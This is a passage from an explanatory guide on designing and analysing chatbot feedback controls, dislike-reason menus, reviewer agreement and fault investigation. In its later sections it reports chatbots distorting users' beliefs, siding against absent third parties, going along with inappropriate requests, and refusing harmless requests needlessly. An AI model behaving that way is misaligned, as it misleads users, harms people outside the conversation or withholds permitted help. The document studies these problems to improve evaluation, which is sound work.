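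Some users also vote without reading both answers carefully. Suppose 70% of careful readers prefer model A to model B, but 40% of all voters choose at random. A then gets 62% of the votes, which makes its lead look smaller than it is. If the careless voters choose the longer answer instead, B could get more votes than A.

Experiments with LLM judges suggest that seeing two answers together makes a rater more sensitive to differences between them, whether or not those differences are relevant. *MENLO* (2025) had models judge how native-like answers were in 47 languages. Comparing answers side by side improved the accuracy of the judges' preferences by up to 18% over scoring each answer alone. But *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) found that irrelevant features changed judges' preferences much more often when they compared answers directly than when they scored them separately. In one test, the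 researchers made answers that ignored the instructions sound more assertive. People may react differently from models, but a team that relies on comparisons should at least check whether raters prefer confident wrong answers.

### Better, same or worse after a second attempt

In 2023, ChatGPT showed a rating question after users asked for a second answer. Rating the new answer took users little effort because they were going to read it anyway. That may be why so many of Cooper and Zafiroglu's respondents had used this control.

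The results are easy to misread because people usually regenerate answers they dislike. Suppose 80% of a chatbot's answers are good, whether they are first or second attempts, and users regenerate only the bad ones. Then 80% of the ratings will be "better", and the other 20% will be "same" if the bad answers are equally bad. A team might wrongly conclude that second attempts are better on average.

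The ratings are useful for measuring how often a second attempt succeeds after the first fails. They are a poor way to compare two versions of a model, since the original answer always comes first and the user has often already rejected it. Some people also regenerate a good answer because they want more ideas, such as another list of cat names.

### Why users rarely explain what went wrong

All of these controls leave out most of what a user could explain. For *Feedback by Design*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people about how they respond when a chatbot disappoints them. Most of the 11 experienced users rephrased or repeated their request. Others started a new chat, switched to another chatbot or fixed the answer themselves. Several of the five inexperienced users didn't know they could give feedback.

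Sharma and colleagues identify four barriers to useful feedback. Chatbots drift from the user's goal, and users give up on steering them back. Facts are hard to check, so users rely on a "gut check". Some users sense that something is wrong but can't put it into words. Others give feedback too short to be useful, such as "try again".

A simple dislike button lets people report a problem they can't explain, but no control can collect information that the user doesn't have. When Sharma and colleagues later examined conversations from a writing task, they found problems with verifiability in about half of the chatbots' responses.

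They also built FeedbackGPT, a ChatGPT-style interface with more ways to give feedback. Users could highlight a passage and comment on it, compare versions, or open a panel where the model asked them to clarify a complaint. Twenty people used both FeedbackGPT and ChatGPT for at least 20 minutes each. With FeedbackGPT, 91% of their feedback messages were specific enough to act on, compared with 66% with ChatGPT, and 58% referred to the goal of the task, compared with 32%. The messages weren't significantly clearer.

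The average message also grew from 242 to 585 characters, though some of the increase may come from the highlighted passages, which the interface attached to the message. The extra detail took effort, and nine of the 20 participants felt that the burden of giving the right feedback was still on them. Participants rated their productivity almost the same with both systems. The study is good evidence that richer controls can improve feedback from volunteers who have set aside an hour. Organic users with a deadline may ignore these controls, so it makes more sense to try them with testers first.

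### What ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini offer

In late 2026, the chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still have two buttons for rating an answer. The companies' help articles on these buttons mention neither a numeric scale nor an exclusive top grade.

Rating controls vary by account. Gemini users have to sign in to rate an answer, and those with school accounts or certain work accounts can't add further feedback to their rating. According to Anthropic's *Manage user feedback settings on Team and Enterprise plans*, the owner of a company's account can turn off Claude's thumbs for everyone in the organisation. If a large law firm did this, dislikes of legal answers could fall overnight.

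Some companies also have users choose between two answers. ChatGPT users sometimes had to do this by May 2024, though OpenAI's current help article on feedback and training doesn't mention it. Google occasionally has developers do the same in AI Studio.

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, sometimes see the question "How is Claude doing this session?" Anthropic's *Data usage* explains that the company stores only the rating unless the user separately agrees to share the session. This protects private code, but Anthropic can't tell what went wrong from a bad rating alone.

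The choice of rating controls should depend on the question the team wants to answer. For most public chatbots, two buttons are a sensible default, perhaps with an occasional comparison that users can skip. Testers can use a top grade or write detailed comments, because they have agreed to spend time on rating.

| Control | Question it can help answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Like and dislike | Which answers pleased or annoyed the people who rated them? | Which of two well-liked models is better |
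| Exclusive top grade, with likes and dislikes | Which model stands out when testers like them all? | Whether a model has improved, unless its rivals stay fixed |
| Numeric scale | How good or bad did the same raters find each answer? | Whether a 3 from one person means the same as a 3 from another |
| Choice between two answers | Which model do people prefer on the same prompts? | Whether either answer was acceptable |
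| Choice with "both good" and "both bad" | Which model do people prefer, and how often do both fail? | Whether length or style decided the vote |
| Better, same or worse | How often does a second attempt rescue a disappointing answer? | Whether one version of a model is better than another |
| Rating of a whole session | Was the user satisfied overall? | Which answer caused the problem |
| Highlights and comments | What exactly should change? | How common the problem is among people who don't comment |

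## Writing and checking the list of dislike reasons

A dislike reason is useful if it helps the team decide what to fix. Users give a thumbs-down both to a false date and to a refusal to answer a harmless question, but the team would fix the first with better sources and the second with a looser safety filter. Users notice that something is wrong and have a few seconds to pick the closest reason on a menu, without thinking about how the team would fix it.

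### Reasons that lead to different repairs

The team can draft the list by writing down the repairs it can make, then working out what a user would notice when each one is needed. Two complaints that lead to the same repair can usually share an entry. If one complaint could lead to two repairs, the team should split it, provided users can tell the two cases apart.

Shuster and colleagues describe an experiment from the BlenderBot 3 project which suggests that knowing where an answer went wrong helps improve a chatbot. The chatbots searched the web before replying, so a bad reply could come from a bad search query, poor use of the results or bad writing. Paid workers identified the step that failed and wrote a better version of it. Training one chatbot, SeeKeR, on these corrections raised its share of good responses from 49.3% to 56.7%, compared with 52.2% when it was trained only on better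 final answers. The workers supplied corrections as well as categories, so a list of reasons alone would achieve less. Ordinary users also rarely see the search query, so their list has to describe symptoms, such as "Out of date", that engineers can trace to a step.

Unsafe answers and needless refusals need separate entries because fixing one often makes the other worse. Suppose a menu has a single entry, "Safety problem", which gets 60 dislikes a month for harmful answers and 40 for needless refusals. The team tightens its filter, and the next month the entry gets 30 for harmful answers and 70 for refusals. The team still sees 100 dislikes, although the chatbot has become safer but needlessly refuses much more often. Fanar's eight reasons included separate entries for harmful content and refusal.

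The entry for refusals should probably read "Refused to answer", so that users don't have to decide whether the refusal was needless. Someone who wanted instructions for making a weapon may well think it was needless. A reviewer can judge later, from the conversation, whether it was.

### Words that users understand

Frik and colleagues found unclear or technical labels in the menus of popular products, including "Being lazy", "text rendering" and "overactive refusal". The eBay staff who evaluated these menus had trouble separating "irrelevant" from "inaccurate". If people who work on such products have trouble telling the two labels apart, users will probably split reports of the same fault between them.

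The 13 eBay users who tried the prototype found most of its eight reasons clear, and generally thought eight was a reasonable number. They had more trouble with the safety terms, mainly taking "unsafe" to mean physical danger and not thinking of harassment or bullying. Those who picked "Stereotyping or bias" also picked "Offensive or inappropriate". Many struggled to imagine a copyright or privacy problem and doubted that they could recognise one.

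Frik and colleagues therefore recommend a single entry called "Potential legal, copyright, or privacy issue". They include "potential" so that users know they don't need legal expertise. They would also replace three entries on bias, offence and harm with two, "Offensive or biased" and "Inappropriate or harmful". The first change is sensible, but the second is less convincing because people could easily disagree about whether an insult is offensive or inappropriate.

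Leaving these subjects out would be worse, because a menu without an entry for bias will record no dislikes for bias, however biased the chatbot is. The menus that Frik and colleagues inspected always covered answer quality, but only sometimes covered bias, harm or offensive content.

Short, specific labels worked best. Nearly all participants preferred "Technical problem" to "There was a technical problem". Several found "Not what I was looking for" vague and felt a thumbs-down already conveyed it. They were more interested in labels such as "Left out important info", which gives the team something to fix.

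### One reason or several

An answer can be wrong, rude and too long all at once, but some products let users pick only one reason. The eBay prototype allowed several, yet most participants either weren't sure of this or assumed they could pick only one. Checkboxes made this option clearer than rounded buttons, though several people were still unsure. The menu should say "Choose all that apply". Otherwise, analysts can't tell whether a user who picked one reason saw only one problem.

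The list also needs an "Other" entry with a text box. eBay's staff thought that "Other" without a text box could give the impression that the company wanted only predictable complaints. Comments are the easiest way to discover which reasons are missing. Users should be able to add a comment to any reason, and the label should make this clear. When the box was labelled "Do you have any other feedback?", some participants thought it was only for problems that weren't on the list.

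The number of reasons a user can pick can change which problem looks biggest. Suppose a user asks how families celebrate Eid al-Fitr, the festival at the end of Ramadan, and the chatbot replies that they traditionally toast it with wine. The answer is false, and it would offend many Muslims because Islam prohibits alcohol. Of 100 people who dislike the answer, 30 object only to the error, 20 only to the offence and 50 to both. If each person can pick only one reason, 35 of those 50 might pick "Factual error" because it comes first in the list.

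| List | Factual error | Culturally inappropriate | Picked both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One choice allowed | 65 | 35 | Not possible |
| Several choices allowed | 80 | 70 | 50 |

With the first list, the error seems to matter almost twice as much as the offence. If the two entries swapped places, the same people might produce 45 and 55, so the team could choose what to fix based on the order of the list.

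With the second list, analysts can also see that half of the people picked both reasons. That combination hints that the model fills gaps in its knowledge of Muslim customs with Western ones. Neither correcting one fact about Eid nor filtering out rude language would fix this. Because the percentages now add up to 150%, the team should report each as a share of the people who disliked the answer.

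### BlenderBot 3's menu

BlenderBot 3 has the fullest public data on dislike reasons, because Meta released users' ratings together with other people's judgements of the same messages. Its error rates are mainly of historical interest, since it dates from August 2022 and current chatbots make far fewer crude mistakes. Its menu of dislike reasons and the way Meta checked that menu are still instructive.

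After a thumbs-down, users could choose "Off Topic / Ignoring me", "Nonsensical / Incorrect", "Rude / Inappropriate", "Looks like Spam / Ads" or "Other". The chatbot then apologised and sometimes asked what it could have done better.

Some of these entries combine complaints that need different fixes. "Nonsensical / Incorrect" covers both gibberish and fluent false claims. The answer about Eid would fit there, or possibly under "Rude / Inappropriate", although it was polite. The spam entry was of little use because users picked it for only about 0.1% of the larger model's early messages.

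Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, analysed about 2.8 million of the chatbot's messages from roughly its first three months. Their figures for how often users rated these messages don't quite match. The text gives 2.6% liked and 2.2% disliked. The table of deployment statistics gives 2.26% liked overall and 2.58% for "standard" conversations, those with little flagged content, so the text's 2.6% may come from the wrong column. Counts in another table, which compares users' ratings with crowdworkers' judgements, work out at about 1.9% liked and 2.0% disliked.

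The differences are small, but the approval share is 54% by the first set of figures, 51% by the second and 48% by the third. Someone could use the same paper to report that likes outnumbered dislikes or the reverse. The results of the check below come from the third table.

### What three crowdworkers thought

Xu and colleagues sampled messages that users had liked, disliked or left unrated. They had three crowdworkers judge each message as good or bad and pick a reason if it was bad, and went with the majority.

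| User's rating | Messages checked | Share crowdworkers judged good |
|---|---|---|
| Liked | 2,965 | 89.7% |
| No rating | 6,207 | 82.5% |
| Disliked as "other" | 1,390 | 70.5% |
| Disliked as nonsensical | 1,515 | 53.2% |
| Disliked as inappropriate | 2,272 | 45.8% |
| Disliked as off topic | 1,495 | 38.4% |

The dislikes are informative. Crowdworkers rejected 61.6% of the messages that users had disliked as off topic, compared with 17.5% of unrated messages. A like is weaker evidence, since crowdworkers approved of most unrated messages.

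Even so, crowdworkers judged about 49% of disliked messages to be good, with each reason weighted by how often users picked it. By the crowdworkers' standard, a team that treated every disliked message as faulty would be wrong about half the time.

This result depends heavily on how the three judgements are combined. In an earlier check of the smaller BlenderBot 3 model, Shuster and colleagues counted a message as disliked if at least one of three crowdworkers disliked it. Crowdworkers agreed with 79% of users' dislikes under that rule, compared with about 51% under the later majority rule.

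The samples were different, but the rule alone could produce a gap of this size. Suppose each crowdworker has a 40% chance of disliking a message, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of the three dislikes it is

1 − 0.6³ ≈ 78%,

while the chance that at least two do is

3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ ≈ 35%.

Anyone who quotes an agreement figure should therefore give the rule with it. Publishing how many messages got zero, one, two or three dislikes would be better still.

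### Why users and crowdworkers disagreed

Some users will have clicked the wrong button, and a few will have tried to mislead the chatbot, but malice probably isn't the main explanation. Xu and colleagues separated out the "adversarial" conversations, in which a safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of messages. Crowdworkers judged 48.2% of the messages that users had disliked as nonsensical in these conversations to be good, compared with 54.4% in standard ones. They therefore agreed with users slightly more often in the adversarial conversations. The pattern was the same for messages disliked as off-topic but reversed for those disliked as inappropriate, of which crowdworkers judged 50.0% to be good in adversarial conversations and 44.0% in standard ones.

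More of the disagreement could come from crowdworkers missing earlier context. Suppose a user says early on that they hate horror films, and the chatbot recommends one twenty messages later. The user has good reason to pick "Ignoring me", but a crowdworker who skims the conversation may see a friendly, relevant recommendation.

The two groups may also have had different standards. Someone chatting for fun might dislike a reply because it was dull, while a crowdworker checking it against a list of faults would find nothing wrong. This could be why crowdworkers approved of so many messages in the "other" category, which users presumably picked when none of the listed faults applied. The 70.5% is therefore weak evidence that those users were mistaken.

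The weight given to crowdworkers' judgments should depend on the reason for the dislike. A careful outsider with access to sources can determine whether a date is wrong, sometimes better than the user can, but has much less authority on whether the user was offended. If three crowdworkers from one country see nothing wrong with an answer that upset a user from another, the team may have chosen the wrong people to judge it.

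The crowdworkers' list had an advantage over the users' menu because it separated "off topic" from "ignoring the last turn", meaning the user's previous message. Crowdworkers judged that 2.1% of the chatbot's messages were off topic and 6.4% ignored the last turn. About three quarters of the complaints in the users' combined category were therefore about ignoring the user, a distinction users couldn't make with their menu.

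When a model changes, crowdworkers and users can also disagree about whether a particular fault has become more common. Xu and colleagues used the ratings to train a new model, BlenderBot 3x, and compared it with a BlenderBot 3 baseline. Crowdworkers judged 2.5% of the new model's responses nonsensical, compared with 4.6% of the baseline's. Users, however, disliked 0.52% of the new model's messages as nonsensical, compared with 0.38% of the baseline's. The user comparison covered only 957 conversations, so the increase probably came from a few clicks. Individual reasons become too rare to interpret long before dislikes as a whole do.

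### Reasons inferred from conversations

A team can also infer reasons from what users write next. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to look for nine kinds of dissatisfaction in about 149,000 multi-turn conversations with ChatGPT. Expert annotators also labelled 50 conversations, and their labels had the following distribution.

| Inferred reason | Share of dissatisfaction labels |
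|---|---|
| Revision | 50.4% |
| Factual error | 18.6% |
| Negative feedback | 9.6% |
| Style | 7.0% |
| Insufficient detail | 5.5% |
| Unrealistic expectation | 4.8% |
| Ignored | 3.9% |
| No engagement | 0.2% |

This list looks very different from a menu of dislike reasons, partly because "Revision" describes what the user did, which was to ask the chatbot to change its answer or keep asking similar questions, rather than a fault in the answer. Someone who writes "Make it shorter" might pick "Too long" on a menu, or might never click dislike at all, because a long first draft was fine as a starting point. "Negative feedback" likewise covers annoyed users, whatever the cause.

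People also act differently when they have no menu. A user who knows that a date is wrong may correct it in the next message, but one who finds an answer offensive may just leave. Complaints can also be too vague to classify. Sharma and colleagues cite "wrong" and "The flow is not natural" as examples of feedback in the WildFeedback data. "Wrong" could refer to a fact, a misunderstood instruction or broken code, and a user with a menu would at least have had to choose.

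The definitions matter as much here as on a menu of reasons. The nine categories include neither harm nor refusal. "Unrealistic expectation" covers users who don't accept the chatbot's limitations, so the team could easily put a user who argues with a needless refusal in that category and record the chatbot's fault as the user's.

GPT-4 also missed many complaints. It found only 48% of the messages that the annotators considered dissatisfied, although they agreed with 83% of the dissatisfied labels it did assign. If it misses polite complaints more often than angry ones, the distribution of reasons will also be skewed. Inferred reasons can still supplement a menu, but a team shouldn't add the two sets of percentages or expect them to match.

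### Asking a follow-up question

Software can also ask the user for the missing detail. After a dislike for factual error, for instance, a chatbot could ask which claim was wrong. *FeedAIde* (Ebrahimi Pourasad, Saghiri and Maalej, 2026) tested a similar idea in an app for gym employees. When someone reported a problem, a language model used a screenshot and a log of recent actions to suggest up to three complaints. The user picked one or wrote their own, and the model then asked two follow-up questions.

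Seven employees reported the same two bugs and two feature requests with this system and with a plain text box. All seven preferred the new system, rating its helpfulness 3.43 out of 4 on average, compared with 1.14 for the text box. Two experts then assessed 54 of the reports. On a scale from 0 to 2, descriptions of what had gone wrong scored 1.50 with the new system and 0.93 with the text box. Seven of the 13 feature requests from the new system explained the underlying problem, compared with none of the 13 from the text box.

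This is encouraging but very limited evidence. The employees were acting out prepared scenarios, and one of the two experts was an author of the paper. Some of the improvement also came from information that the software collected automatically, such as the steps that led to a bug. The comparison was with an empty box, so it doesn't show that follow-up questions are better than a good list of reasons.

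There are some reasons for caution about using the method in a chatbot. The suggested complaints matched what the user wanted to report only about 30% of the time, and each request took 10 to 20 seconds to load. Users in a hurry might accept a suggestion that is only roughly right. The experts also noticed that the questions often refined the user's proposed solution without uncovering the problem. The software could save the dislike and the reason before asking one optional question, so that the rating isn't lost if the user leaves.

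### Checking the list

Once the menu has been in use for a few weeks, the team can test it by having two reviewers label the same answers. The team should start with a random sample of perhaps 200 disliked answers, mixed with some liked and unrated ones so that the reviewers don't assume every answer is bad. Each reviewer reads the whole conversation and picks reasons from the menu without seeing what the user or the other reviewer chose.

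The team then measures agreement for each reason separately. Raw agreement can be misleading for rare reasons, since two reviewers who almost never pick "Harmful" will agree on nearly everything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Here is a hypothetical result for 200 disliked answers, in which each reviewer picks a given reason equally often.

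| | Factual error | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Both reviewers picked it | 70 | 4 |
| Only one reviewer picked it | 20 | 12 |
| Neither picked it | 110 | 184 |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 94% |
| Kappa | 0.79 | 0.37 |

"Harmful" has the higher raw agreement, but the reviewers agreed on only 4 of the 16 answers that either of them considered harmful. With so few cases, the kappa is also very uncertain. The team should review extra answers that users disliked for rare reasons, as Xu and colleagues did when they checked all 2,272 messages that users had disliked as inappropriate.

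No single kappa threshold applies to every reason. The annotators in *WildFeedback* reached only 0.54 on whether a user was dissatisfied at all. The two experts in *FeedAIde* reached 0.91 on bug reports, but they had a detailed coding guide and only two bugs to consider. Writing a short guide with examples of each reason is probably the easiest way to improve agreement.

The next step is to compare the reasons the reviewers chose with the reasons the users chose. If the reviewers disagree with each other, the category is probably vague. If they agree with each other but not with the users, the label may be misleading, or the users may know something that isn't in the conversation. Comments can help distinguish these cases.

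If people often confuse two reasons, the team can consider merging them, but only if both lead to the same repair. "Irrelevant" and "Ignored my question" could probably share an entry. "Harmful" and "Refused to answer" should stay separate even if people often confuse them, and the team should reword them and test them again. The team can consider splitting a reason if reviewers keep finding two different faults in it. It should also review the comments under "Other". If 15 out of 50 are about the chatbot answering in the wrong language, that problem needs its own entry.

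Changing the list makes new ratings harder to compare with old ones. If two reasons are merged, analysts can add their old counts together, counting a dislike only once if the user picked both. If one reason is split, they have to reread the old disliked responses to sort them into the new categories. The team should store the list's version with every rating and, for a few weeks after a change, randomly assign users to the old or new list. If "Factual error" falls from 40% to 30% of dislikes only among users who see the new list, the new list probably caused the drop, rather than a change in the chatbot.

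## Turning ratings into findings about capability gaps and harms

A dislike reason narrows down what annoyed a user, but the team still has to work out what, if anything, is broken. There is no standard way to do this. At workshops on monitoring deployed AI systems held by NIST, the US standards agency, participants complained about a lack of standards, and one found it unclear what the plan was once someone had detected an anomaly (NIST, 2026).

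A team can group the dislikes, divide the number in each group by that group's traffic, and read a random sample. It can then reproduce the failure, find its source, and add the failure to a regression test (a set of past failures that the team reruns before each release). After the fix, the team can watch the dislike rate. The early steps take little effort, and they can save the team from spending weeks on a fault that doesn't exist.

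### Finding the group with the problem

The team first sorts the dislikes by topic, language and model version. A language model can label the topics, but it has to label a random sample of all answers as well as the disliked ones so that the team knows how much traffic each topic gets. Here is how 8,000 dislikes might break down for a hypothetical chatbot that gives a million answers a month.

| Topic | Answers | Dislikes | Dislike rate, out of all answers |
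|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 500,000 | 3,000 | 0.6% |
| Coding | 300,000 | 2,700 | 0.9% |
| Medicines | 20,000 | 400 | 2.0% |
| Everything else | 180,000 | 1,900 | 1.1% |

Writing has the most dislikes only because it is so popular, and its dislike rate is the lowest of any topic. An answer about medicines is more than three times as likely to get a dislike as a response to a writing request. A wrong dose can also do far more harm than a badly written birthday poem, so the team should probably look at medicines first even if the rates were equal.

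Splitting the data too finely creates false alarms. Twenty topics, 10 languages and three model versions make 600 groups. Suppose each group has 500 answers and the true dislike rate is 0.8% in every group, so a group gets four dislikes on average. By chance alone, about five of the 600 groups will get ten or more. The team can set a minimum group size, or check whether a group still stands out the following week.

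Sometimes a fault mainly affects a group of requests that nobody thought to check separately. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a bug in August 2025 that sent about 0.8% of requests for one Claude model to the wrong servers. Suppose users dislike 1% of normal answers and 10% of the faulty ones. The overall dislike rate then rises from 1% to 1.07%, too small a change to notice. An analyst who grouped dislikes by server would see the difference.

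Anthropic found the early complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation. Two more bugs followed in late August, with different symptoms on different platforms. Then a routine change to how the company spread traffic between servers made the first bug much worse. In the worst hour, that bug affected 16% of the model's requests. Together, the complaints looked like a random, inconsistent decline.

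### Reading a sample and reproducing the failure

Suppose 4,000 of the 20,000 answers about medicines were in Arabic, and these got 240 of the 400 dislikes. Their dislike rate is 6%, compared with 1% for other languages, so the team should start with the Arabic conversations. A random sample of 50 disliked Arabic answers will almost certainly include a fault that causes a tenth of those dislikes, but it has about a 60% chance of missing one that causes a hundredth of them.

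The sample should be random because the conversations reviewers most want to read, such as those with long, angry comments, may be about unusual problems. Reviewers should also expect to find nothing wrong with many of the answers, which is what happened when crowdworkers recruited by Xu and colleagues reviewed BlenderBot 3's.

Comparing disliked answers with answers on the same topic that nobody disliked helps show what caused the dislikes. If 60% of the disliked answers give an adult dose for a child, but only 5% of the others do, the dose probably explains the dislikes. If the figure is 60% in both groups, the dislikes must have some other cause, and the chatbot has a dangerous fault that most users haven't noticed.

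Privacy rules can make this comparison difficult. Anthropic limits its engineers' access to conversations that users haven't reported, which protects users but prevented the engineers from examining some of the faulty answers. A dislike is valuable partly because it allows someone to read the conversation.

To reproduce the failure, the team sends the same conversation to the same model version with the same settings. It has to do this many times because a chatbot can answer the same question differently. If the wrong dose appears in 5% of attempts, the team has about a 36% chance of not seeing it in 20 attempts, and about a 5% chance of not seeing it in 60.

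A team that can't reproduce a complaint, even after a thorough attempt, shouldn't conclude that the user was mistaken, because its engineers may not be using quite the same product as the public. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a March 2026 bug that deleted Claude's earlier reasoning at every turn once a session had been idle for more than an hour. Users complained that Claude had become forgetful and repetitive. Two unrelated changes made the bug hard to reproduce inside the company, and engineers took over a week to find the cause.

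### Finding the source

The team can look for the source of the fault by changing one thing at a time. In the example of the children's doses, it could ask the same question in English, try the previous model version, remove the system prompt, or paste in the medicine's official leaflet. Suppose both versions get the dose wrong in Arabic without the leaflet, but the chatbot gets it right both in English and when given the Arabic leaflet. The model then probably lacks enough information about medicines in Arabic. The team can reasonably call the fault a capability gap only after it has evidence like this.

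Users can't tell a weaker model from a fault in the software around it. In the 2025 case, all three causes were infrastructure bugs. In the 2026 case, besides the bug with idle sessions, Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning and told Claude to keep its answers short. The instruction to keep answers short had passed several weeks of internal testing. Engineers then ran a broader set of tests, removing lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each. One test showed a 3% drop in performance, and Anthropic immediately withdrew the instruction.

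Anthropic says it was able to find and fix these faults because users sent reports through a feedback command or posted examples that engineers could reproduce. A rise in dislikes might have prompted the same investigation, but it would have given the engineers much less information.

### Testing the repair and watching the rate

Once the team knows the source, it should turn the failure into a regression test. For the doses, it could write 100 questions covering different medicines, ages and Arabic dialects. An answer would pass if it gave the right dose for a child or sent the user to a pharmacist. The team should leave users' personal details out of the questions, and keep the questions out of the training data so that the model can't pass by memorising the answers.

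Microsoft recommends building test sets from user feedback in this way. Similarly, after one of its 2025 bugs put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, Anthropic added a check for unexpected characters that runs before each deployment. Its existing tests had missed the decline in answer quality, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

The dislike rate for Arabic answers about medicines should fall after the fix, but it could also fall without it, because the team chose this group for its unusually high rate, and unusually high rates tend to fall by themselves. The five groups out of 600 that stood out by chance would probably drop from ten dislikes to about four the next month, and any team that had tried to fix them would think it had succeeded. An A/B test of the fix avoids this mistake, since chance affects both arms of the test equally.

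The team should track how often the fault occurs across all answers, not its share of the dislikes, because that share will rise if other faults become rarer, even if this one is as common as before. *Who's in Charge?* found that conversations that could distort users' beliefs or decisions became more common among rated Claude conversations during 2025. One possible reason it gives is that better models left users with fewer ordinary failures to complain about.

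### Harms too rare to show up in the ratings

This procedure finds common faults well, but it can easily miss rare, serious ones. If a chatbot gives a million answers a day, one in 10,000 is harmful, and users report 2% of the harmful ones by clicking dislike, then users report two of the 100 harmful answers each day.

1,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 100 harmful answers a day

100 × 2% = 2 reports a day

If users dislike 2% of all answers, those two reports are among 20,000 dislikes. A reviewer who reads 200 random dislikes a day will find one of them about every 50 days. By then the chatbot will have given about 5,000 harmful answers.

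In this example, users dislike 2% of all answers and 2% of harmful ones, so harmful answers are equally common among the dislikes and the rest of the traffic, at one in 10,000. Reading dislikes helps only if users are more likely to dislike a harmful answer than an ordinary one. If they disliked 20% of harmful answers, the dislikes would contain ten times as many.

The team therefore needs a priority queue, so that reviewers see the potentially most serious cases first. Dislikes marked "Harmful" should go near the top, but a parent who spots a dangerous dose might choose "Factual error". A classifier can look for these cases. If it catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it will flag about 200 of the 20,000 dislikes, usually including both real reports. A small team can read that many conversations in a day.

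That still leaves 98 harmful answers a day that nobody reported. Running the same classifier on all the traffic would catch about 90 of the 100, but it would also raise 10,000 false alarms. The team could read a sample of the flagged answers, or make the classifier stricter and miss more harmful ones. The team can also use each confirmed report to find similar answers. After one report of an adult dose for a child, it can search all recent answers about children's medicines, including those nobody rated.

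Some real problems are about this rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of messages, or one in 10,000, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. These signs of distress are as hard to count as harmful answers, though they aren't the same thing. OpenAI looks for them with detection systems instead of ratings, and accepts some false alarms to avoid missing too many real cases. It warns that small differences in method can change the estimates considerably.

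Once the conversations are found, someone still has to judge whether the answers were harmful. Clinicians who assessed ChatGPT's answers to sensitive conversations agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI also tests its models on deliberately difficult conversations before release, which gives it many more examples of rare situations than a random sample of traffic would.

An absence of reports is very weak evidence of safety. If a chatbot gives 100 harmful answers a day and these lead to an average of two reports, about one day a week will have no reports. The table shows how many harmful answers there could be on a day without reports, using a 95% confidence limit.

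| Share of harmful answers that users report | Average reports from 100 harmful answers | Harmful answers possible on a day with no reports |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 | Up to about 15 |
| 2% | 2 | Up to about 150 |
| 0.2% | 0.2 | Up to about 1,500 |

The team usually doesn't know which row it is in. It can make a rough estimate by searching all traffic for harmful answers, having reviewers confirm 500 of them, and counting how many of those got a dislike. The result will vary by type of harm and may be close to zero for some.

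### What users can't or don't report

Users can't report an error they haven't noticed. *Who's in Charge?* looked for Claude conversations in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, such as conspiracy theories, and sometimes acted on them. These conversations had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was much lower than average in conversations where users seemed to have acted against their own values, for instance by sending a message Claude had drafted, and many of those users had expressed regret. This suggests that ratings reflect this sort of harm mainly after the user recognises it.

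The comparison has limits, because it is impossible to know how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. But users who do get accurate answers can dislike them. In an experiment in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), the assistant that was most accurate under pressure from the user also got lower satisfaction ratings than the others.

Some users get a harmful answer because they asked for one, and someone who wants a scam email will like a convincing one. Liu and colleagues found that the prompts behind praised answers were slightly more toxic than random prompts. When they read examples, they saw users praising chatbots for going along with inappropriate requests, sometimes to encourage the chatbots to go further.

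The victim of the scam can't rate the conversation, and neither can less obvious third parties. *Who's in Charge?* describes conversations in which Claude called people in users' lives "toxic", "narcissistic" or "abusive" and recommended what to do about the relationship. The user may find this helpful, but the partner, who might have told a very different story, never sees the conversation. A public complaint form for non-users would help a little, but most people affected will never learn that a chatbot was involved.

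A high approval share doesn't show that these harms are absent. The team has to look for them in random samples of traffic and in tests it designs itself, with reviewers who consider the interests of people outside the conversation.

### Complaints about correct refusals

Users also sometimes complain when the chatbot has done the right thing. In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model, which scores answers, on users' reactions in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with GPT models. They used a language model to sort users' next messages by how satisfied the users seemed. In a preliminary sample of 10,000, about 17% were negative, 1% were positive and the rest expressed no clear opinion.

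Some of the negative messages came from users whose sensitive requests the chatbot had rightly refused. Peng and colleagues had a language model look for these cases, and it corrected about 572 labels, or about 0.3% of the 186,000 examples in the final dataset. They then trained a version of the smaller reward model without the corrections and tested both versions.

| Test | With corrections | Without corrections |
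|---|---|---|
| Sensitive request, where refusing is right | 90.4% | 28.5% |
| Harmless request, where answering is right | 72.0% | 97.0% |

Without the corrections, the reward model scored an answer higher than a refusal almost regardless of the request. A chatbot trained to maximize those scores would probably become much less safe. But the corrected model wrongly scored the refusal higher for 28% of harmless requests, compared with 3% before the corrections.

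Suppose refusals get 500 dislikes a week, and reviewers who read the requests find that 400 of the refusals were correct. The team then has 100 needless refusals to investigate, and loosening the filter until all 500 complaints disappeared would be a serious mistake. The reviewers need a written policy to judge against, but they should be willing to question it, because approving every refusal that follows the policy will never show them whether the policy is too strict.

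### Do complaints carry usable information?

Two studies reached conflicting conclusions about the usefulness of complaints that users typed into the chat. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to find negative feedback in conversations from WildChat and from LMSYS, a collection from a site where people mostly try out and compare models. They then had it write two new answers to each request, one based on the request, the old answer and the complaint, and the other based on the request alone.

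A reward model then compared the new answers. On LMSYS, the answer written using the complaint won 48% of the time when the reward model was given the complaint, and 19% when it wasn't. Even in the more favourable test, using the complaint was no better than starting again.

Liu and colleagues also trained two small models, Vicuna and Mistral, on 20,000 new answers of each kind. They tested the models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-part questions, and WildBench, which has longer and harder requests. GPT-4 scored the models' answers.

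| Conversations | Model | MT-Bench, without → with complaints | WildBench, without → with complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS | Vicuna | 6.53 → 6.68 | 28.7 → 24.5 |
| LMSYS | Mistral | 5.87 → 5.86 | 49.0 → 41.5 |
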